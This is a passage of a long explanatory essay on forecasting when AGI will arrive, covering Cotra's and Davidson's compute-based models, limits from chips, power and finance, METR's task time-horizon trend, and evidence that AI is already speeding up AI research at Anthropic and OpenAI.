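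Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Later research instead found much faster progress on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remained. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

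Most critics had instead attacked the anchors as arbitrary guesses. Alexander finds that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Using only the human brain anchor, with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem when he argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and gave the algorithm estimate as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used fixed values where she should have used ranges. Her model therefore looked more certain than it was, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now near the middle of the range under debate.

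Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought researchers would look for one if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s to reach AGI. No such AI has appeared, though his view that AGI would come sooner than Cotra predicted has held up well.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on when AGI will arrive. This defence is reasonable, but limits decades apart cannot settle whether AGI is five or twenty years away.

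### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. In his model, AI that can do some human work speeds up research on algorithms and chips and attracts more investment, so effective compute grows faster as AGI approaches. He defined AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, crossing that gap would take about seven years, but the median in his simulation was three years.

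His published *Monte Carlo analysis* ran the model many times with values drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. The median date for AGI was 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and an 80% chance by about 2070. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the model, it gave 2030.

A simple calculation shows why growth made such a difference. Davidson used a median requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had used about 10<sup>23</sup>, a gap of 13 orders of magnitude. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 23 years, in 2043. With growth of 10.7-fold, it closes in less than 13 years, around the end of 2032, even without feedback. The exact match with Davidson's median is partly luck, because his model includes many more factors.

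The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the gap that remains today. Epoch AI finds that leading training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Threefold yearly gains in algorithms would add a factor of about 700 over six years. Together they would cover almost seven of the 13 orders of magnitude, leaving a gap of slightly more than a millionfold, which would take about five and a half years to close at 13-fold yearly growth. If the requirement were 10<sup>31</sup> operations, which Davidson also tried, the gap would be only about 14-fold, or roughly one year's growth.

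Growth data can't show which requirement is right. Crox's rerun shows that better growth figures would have produced a forecast close to today's, which counts in favour of the method. It doesn't show that today's forecasts are right, because both the original and the rerun took the requirement from a comparison with brains. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the more recent AI Futures Model sets its requirement from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

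Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested, and to compare predictions with outcomes as they come in. The algorithm estimate supports their case, since changing that one number, which Cotra herself had flagged as weak, moved the forecast by more than a decade.

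### Limits on chips, power and data

All these dates assume that growth continues until the gap closes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

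The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the total.

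Keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 49% more performance each year. Epoch AI supposes that the industry might invest $1 trillion in 2027, in which case it would have to invest about $19 trillion in 2030, perhaps a sixth of everything the world produces. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't predict that progress would otherwise stop, because companies could keep adding chips at a constant level of spending, and both chips and algorithms would keep improving.

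Chip factories may also expand too slowly, even if customers have the money to buy more chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's leading AI chips. Todd observes that TSMC could expand AI production quickly while most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones, but AI already takes about half. New factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In Todd's pessimistic case, ASML's output would allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would then grow by roughly 50% a year. Several years of very high profits could pay for a faster expansion. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, also held back AI chip output in 2025.

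Electricity supply has not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

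Further growth in AI computing across the country would strain the electricity supply. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales hold steady, and that another tenfold expansion would require 40% or more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. But paying more doesn't immediately produce permits, grid connections or skilled workers, so limited power seems more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

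Companies once worried about running out of text to train on. Todd argues that reinforcement learning has largely removed this limit. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and its developer can keep the correct solutions as training data for the next model. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. It is slower and more expensive for work such as business strategy, where someone has to judge the result or wait to see how it turns out. A shortage of data may therefore hold back some abilities while others improve quickly, which complicates forecasts that assume AGI will arrive at a certain amount of compute.

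### Money

Spending on compute has grown faster than most companies could finance from their own income. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

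Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's example to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders supplied almost the full amount. In the largest deal, they committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders provided the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

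The example shows that a young company can borrow on this scale, but most of the loans depended on the credit of Broadcom or Google. Suppliers can offer such guarantees only while they have investors' trust. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before AI shares fell that autumn. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and may make lenders more cautious. Work on data centres already under construction would continue, so any effect on compute would probably appear a year or more later.

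Some people in the industry already regard finance as the main constraint. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips reports that capital is replacing compute as the primary bottleneck. The article cites Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The two views are compatible, because smaller companies can struggle to borrow while Anthropic does not.

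### Whether AGI becomes less likely each year after the early 2030s

In his 2025 essay, first published as "The case for AGI by 2030", Todd argued from these limits that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. He counts researchers as well as compute among these inputs. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and there will not be enough talented people for many more increases of that size. New discoveries also get harder to make, so a constant number of researchers would produce slower progress.

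If compute growth alone slowed as Todd describes, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically, the same progress would take five to seven. He therefore expects a decisive period around 2028 to 2032. Either AI becomes good enough to generate the revenue for its own expansion and do much of the research, or progress slows and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year goes down.

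Suppose such a slowdown meant that effective compute grew 13-fold a year for four years, then threefold a year as compute rose by half and algorithms doubled in efficiency annually. Of the table's invented gaps, the millionfold one would take 7.2 years to close instead of 5.4, and the trillionfold one almost 20 years instead of 10.8. The slowdown would therefore delay AGI by less than two years if the gap is small, but by about nine if it is large.

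Suppose a forecaster has no idea how large the gap is and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 13-fold a year covers 1.1 orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI in the first year is about 9%. Each year without AGI leaves fewer possibilities, and the chance rises to 13% in the fourth year. In the fifth year it would reach 15% if growth stayed the same, but only 6% if growth dropped to threefold. Todd's reasoning is therefore sound as long as AGI depends on reaching some unknown level of effective compute. After the drop, however, the chance would slowly rise again as the remaining possibilities ran out, unless the forecaster also thought that no amount of compute might be enough.

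Todd's own rough probabilities imply a smaller drop. He gives 40% to a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029, the yearly chance is about 16% in those years and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If it also covers 2030, the yearly chance stays at 12 or 13% through 2035. Todd says his figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so they can't settle how large the drop will be, but they imply that most of it comes after 2035.

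The argument is weaker if AGI requires a new idea. Suppose the yearly chance of finding one depends on how many researchers are looking and how many experiments they can run. Both numbers would probably be higher in 2035 than in 2026 even if their growth had slowed, so the chance could be higher too. Todd can reply that each new idea takes more work than the last, and that researchers will already have tried the easier ones. The strength of this reply depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and the evidence on that comes from improvements to existing methods, not from fundamental breakthroughs.

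The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* (2025) forecast that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would keep growing exponentially until 2030. Since then, new chip capacity has grown much more slowly than it did in 2023, as Todd's argument implies, but AI revenue has grown fast enough for the leading companies to keep expanding. Todd puts that revenue at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled annually for over four years. Another four years at that rate would bring it close to $10 trillion, enough to pay for much larger computing projects. But AI would have to do a large share of the world's office work to generate that much revenue, so companies could afford to escape the slowdown only if AI were already close to AGI.

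## The argument from the length of tasks AI can complete

A newer forecasting method extrapolates from the length of tasks AI can already complete. Unlike forecasts based on compute, it doesn't require an estimate of how much calculation AGI would take, which nobody can measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in March 2025. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can pick a horizon that might amount to AGI and calculate when the trend will reach it.

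According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople often share the chart of this trend, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work that take seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One task of about an hour was to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program to do it. A computer scores every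 task.

METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, though researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI model was given tools for running code and attempted each task about eight times.

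Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is the logistic function. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4<sup>−1/*β*</sup>, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap means *β* is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

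The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks close to GPT-5's own horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

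### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its results, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They also saw signs of faster growth since 2024, but had only seven leading models from that period.

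METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimate of the time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

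The table gives METR's estimates from 2023 to mid-2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
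| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above that length. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

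In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a harder set of tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

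At the original rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. It reached 27 hours instead, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months, but the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6 in March, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original prediction, which shows that a single noisy estimate can mislead.

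### Extending the trend

If growth stays exponential, the time until a model reaches a target horizon is

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(target / current)

where *D* is the doubling time and the logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach it in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At seven months per doubling it would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

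The next table applies the same calculation to other targets. The columns for 80% success assume that today's 80% horizon is a fifth of 27 hours, or 5.4 hours. All figures are in months from November 2026.

| Target | 50% success, doubling in 3.6 months | 50% success, doubling in 7 months | 80% success, doubling in 3.6 months | 80% success, doubling in 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-week (40 hours) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
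| Work-month (167 hours) | 9 | 18 | 18 | 35 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 43 | 31 | 60 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 34 | 67 | 43 | 83 |

Forecasters can use METR's data correctly and still reach different dates. One who would accept tasks of a work-month at 50% success and expects fast growth gets a date in 2027, while one who wants ten work-years at 80% success and expects slow growth gets 2033.

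In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made their own extrapolation to tasks that take one work-month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would put the date in 2027 or even late 2026. Progress since then has been much closer to the faster trend.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about eight months at the current rate of growth, or 16 months at the older rate. The delay could be shorter, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the shape of the curve used. METR (2026) analysed its modelling choices and found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

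*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explores a different curve, which assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's results suggest that this is too simple, because the model always succeeds or always fails on more tasks of similar length than a constant risk of failure would produce.

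Many employers would want much higher reliability. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, and the logistic curve with a fivefold gap gives about eight minutes. At a 3.6-month doubling time, models would need roughly two more years to complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate.

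### Whether the trend holds outside software

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, so METR tests the kind of work at which models improve fastest. Most jobs involve other people and have less clear criteria for success. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

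The November update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

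METR replies that models can be worse at other kinds of work and still improve at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Later work by METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed. If the horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter but doubles every 3.6 months, that field is only two years behind.

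This reply works well for moderately messy tasks but is weaker for work such as choosing a research direction, where results may take years to appear. Even the messiest of the original tasks were scored automatically, so the trend across those tasks is poor evidence about work that nobody can score quickly.

Evidence from real workplaces is less favourable to METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, he estimated horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The corresponding horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Those longer horizons were converted from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR.

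A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so by itself it would delay each date by 18 months at the current rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is more damaging than the gap, because the delay would keep getting longer if the slow growth continued. But four months is a short period, and an 80% success rate is a difficult standard to apply to workplace data. Employees may give an AI tasks that it cannot complete because it lacks information or access. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible for these reasons, even a perfect AI could not exceed 80%. This problem would affect a comparison at 50% success much less.

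### The difficulty of timing long tasks

Testing whether AI can do a month's work requires at least one person, and ideally several, to spend a month on the same task. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges the imprecision. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

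These errors affect the growth rate less than the horizons. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

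An error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or eight months if it is seven. Even a tenfold error would move it by 12 or 23 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose quick work would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The true growth rate would then be higher than METR reports.

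*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how long tasks take people without a new human study for every benchmark. It uses the results of many AI models to place each task on a scale of difficulty, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. For tasks longer than any that people have done, the estimates depend on the relationship between difficulty and human time staying the same.

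The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI is uneven even among METR's existing tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from two to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

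Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart. But the easy range doesn't explain the most recent progress, because all of that growth took place above it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

### What horizon would count as AGI

Nobody has established that any particular horizon amounts to AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose a work-month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI could found companies and make scientific discoveries if it could outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task. They also noted that new employees often become useful after about a month. But Ngo was writing about tasks of every kind, while METR's forecast covers only software and research tasks.

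A long horizon on METR's test also doesn't make an AI equal to an experienced employee. METR gives people and models the same instructions and little background, so the human times are those of a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues used real maintenance tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who normally looked after the code. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work equals 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an insider's, and reaching 27 hours of an insider's work would take another eight to 15 months at the current rate.

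A shorter horizon might also be enough. METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily divide it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Few employees ever spend a year on a single indivisible task. Most finish one piece of work, get feedback and start another, so an AI with a horizon of a few weeks might be able to do most of their work. It would still need someone to plan the pieces and notice when the plan was failing, unless it could do that itself.

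The work-year is therefore a convenient target for calculation, and the evidence doesn't favour it over a month or a decade. The choice of target matters most if growth is slow. Choosing ten work-years instead of a work-month delays the forecast date by about two years if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and by about four years if it doubles every seven months.

### Whether the trend will bend

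METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. A good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues expected growth to speed up with better training for long tasks and, eventually, the automation of AI research, while limits on compute could slow it.

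One argument for acceleration is that AGI might be able to complete tasks of any length. People who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, because they know how to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes. If AI acquires the same skills, each doubling of task length should be easier than the last. An argument for slower growth is that the fast trend began around the time companies started spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Companies can expand this training faster than their total compute only until it takes up a large share of that compute, and the trend may slow after that.

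Even a slight change in the doubling time from one doubling to the next would shift the dates. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. A model would reach a work-year in 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time, ten work-years in 23 months instead of 34, and an infinite horizon after three years. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, a work-year would take 29 months and ten work-years 53. The current data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a 10% difference in doubling time is well within the measurement error.

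The limits on compute may matter less for the nearer targets. At the current rate, models would reach a work-year horizon in 2028, before most of the slowdown Todd expects around 2030. At the older rate, they would reach it just as growth in compute was slowing. Automated research could also speed up progress before limits on compute slow it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is already making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

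## The argument from AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, forecasts that only extrapolate from past trends will give dates that are too late. Better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Forecasters who think the loop is strong expect AGI soon after AI takes over the research, while those who think it is weak give dates close to what the trends imply.

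### Why speeding up staff twofold does not double progress

AI can't quickly add chips, so it mainly speeds up progress by helping to find better algorithms. That work takes compute as well as labour, because researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea. Even if AI writes the code for an experiment in five minutes, the experiment may still take a week to run.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally. If compute is fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers who work twice as fast produce only 1.41 times as much.

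The effect on overall progress is smaller still. In Todd's figures, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithms. If algorithmic research went 1.41 times as fast, the threefold gain would become 4.7-fold and effective compute would grow 19-fold a year, which is 18% faster when measured in orders of magnitude.

Doubling the pace of progress would mean going from 12-fold growth a year to 144-fold. Compute would still supply a factor of four, so algorithms would have to supply a factor of 36, which would require algorithmic research to go 3.3 times as fast. Under Cotra's own assumptions, it would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She allows for a range of two to three and squares it to estimate that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive.

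Diminishing returns further increase how much AI has to help. Companies used to make up for them by hiring more people and buying more chips. If progress speeds up, ideas get harder to find sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of progress at twice the old rate, AI would have to provide about a tenfold speed-up, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

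Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for the speedup from AI. A fourfold acceleration means the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff thought, wrote code and held meetings four times as fast. Having ten times as many employees would not have the same effect as having employees who work ten times as fast, because people can't divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

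### Trials and surveys of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. METR measured it in a 2025 trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

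METR's February 2026 update found that AI had become modestly helpful, with an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part, so the trial lost some of the people whom AI helps most. This problem gets worse as AI improves.

Employees at AI companies report much larger gains. In Anthropic's surveys, the average estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Cotra cites later informal reports of about 12x, close to her own guess of 10x. In April, Redwood Research considered even a 4x serial acceleration very unlikely.

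METR also criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

The 2025 trial gives some idea of how wrong such reports can be. The developers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their true uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported uplift of 12 would really be 8, which is still very large. But nobody has shown that the error stays the same size as uplift grows, and it could be much larger.

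Output per employee provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that researchers became more than twice as productive. In a simple model where coding contributes a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code would double the output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

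### How much research OpenAI's agents complete unaided

By OpenAI's count, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026 and that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026), up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

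These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If AI does 46% of the necessary work with no human effort and people must do the rest, output can rise at most 1.9-fold under the bottleneck formula from the economics of automation. Allowing fairly easy substitution between tasks raises that limit to 3.4-fold.

Several things could narrow the gap. An agent that fails may still leave a researcher with a half-finished program that needs only an hour's work. Researchers can shift towards projects that suit the agents, and can run analyses that nobody would have had time for before. They probably also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rate understates the improvement since March. OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ. Even so, the OpenAI figures fit a twofold or threefold uplift better than a tenfold one.

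The agents are also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list prices for its own models, but the chips that run agents can't be used for experiments at the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took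 no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

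When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's figures the better guide. METR couldn't determine which explanation is right.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The distinction affects when AGI would arrive, because a faster pace adds extra progress every month rather than only once.

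METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" and that such contributions might come soon. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back.

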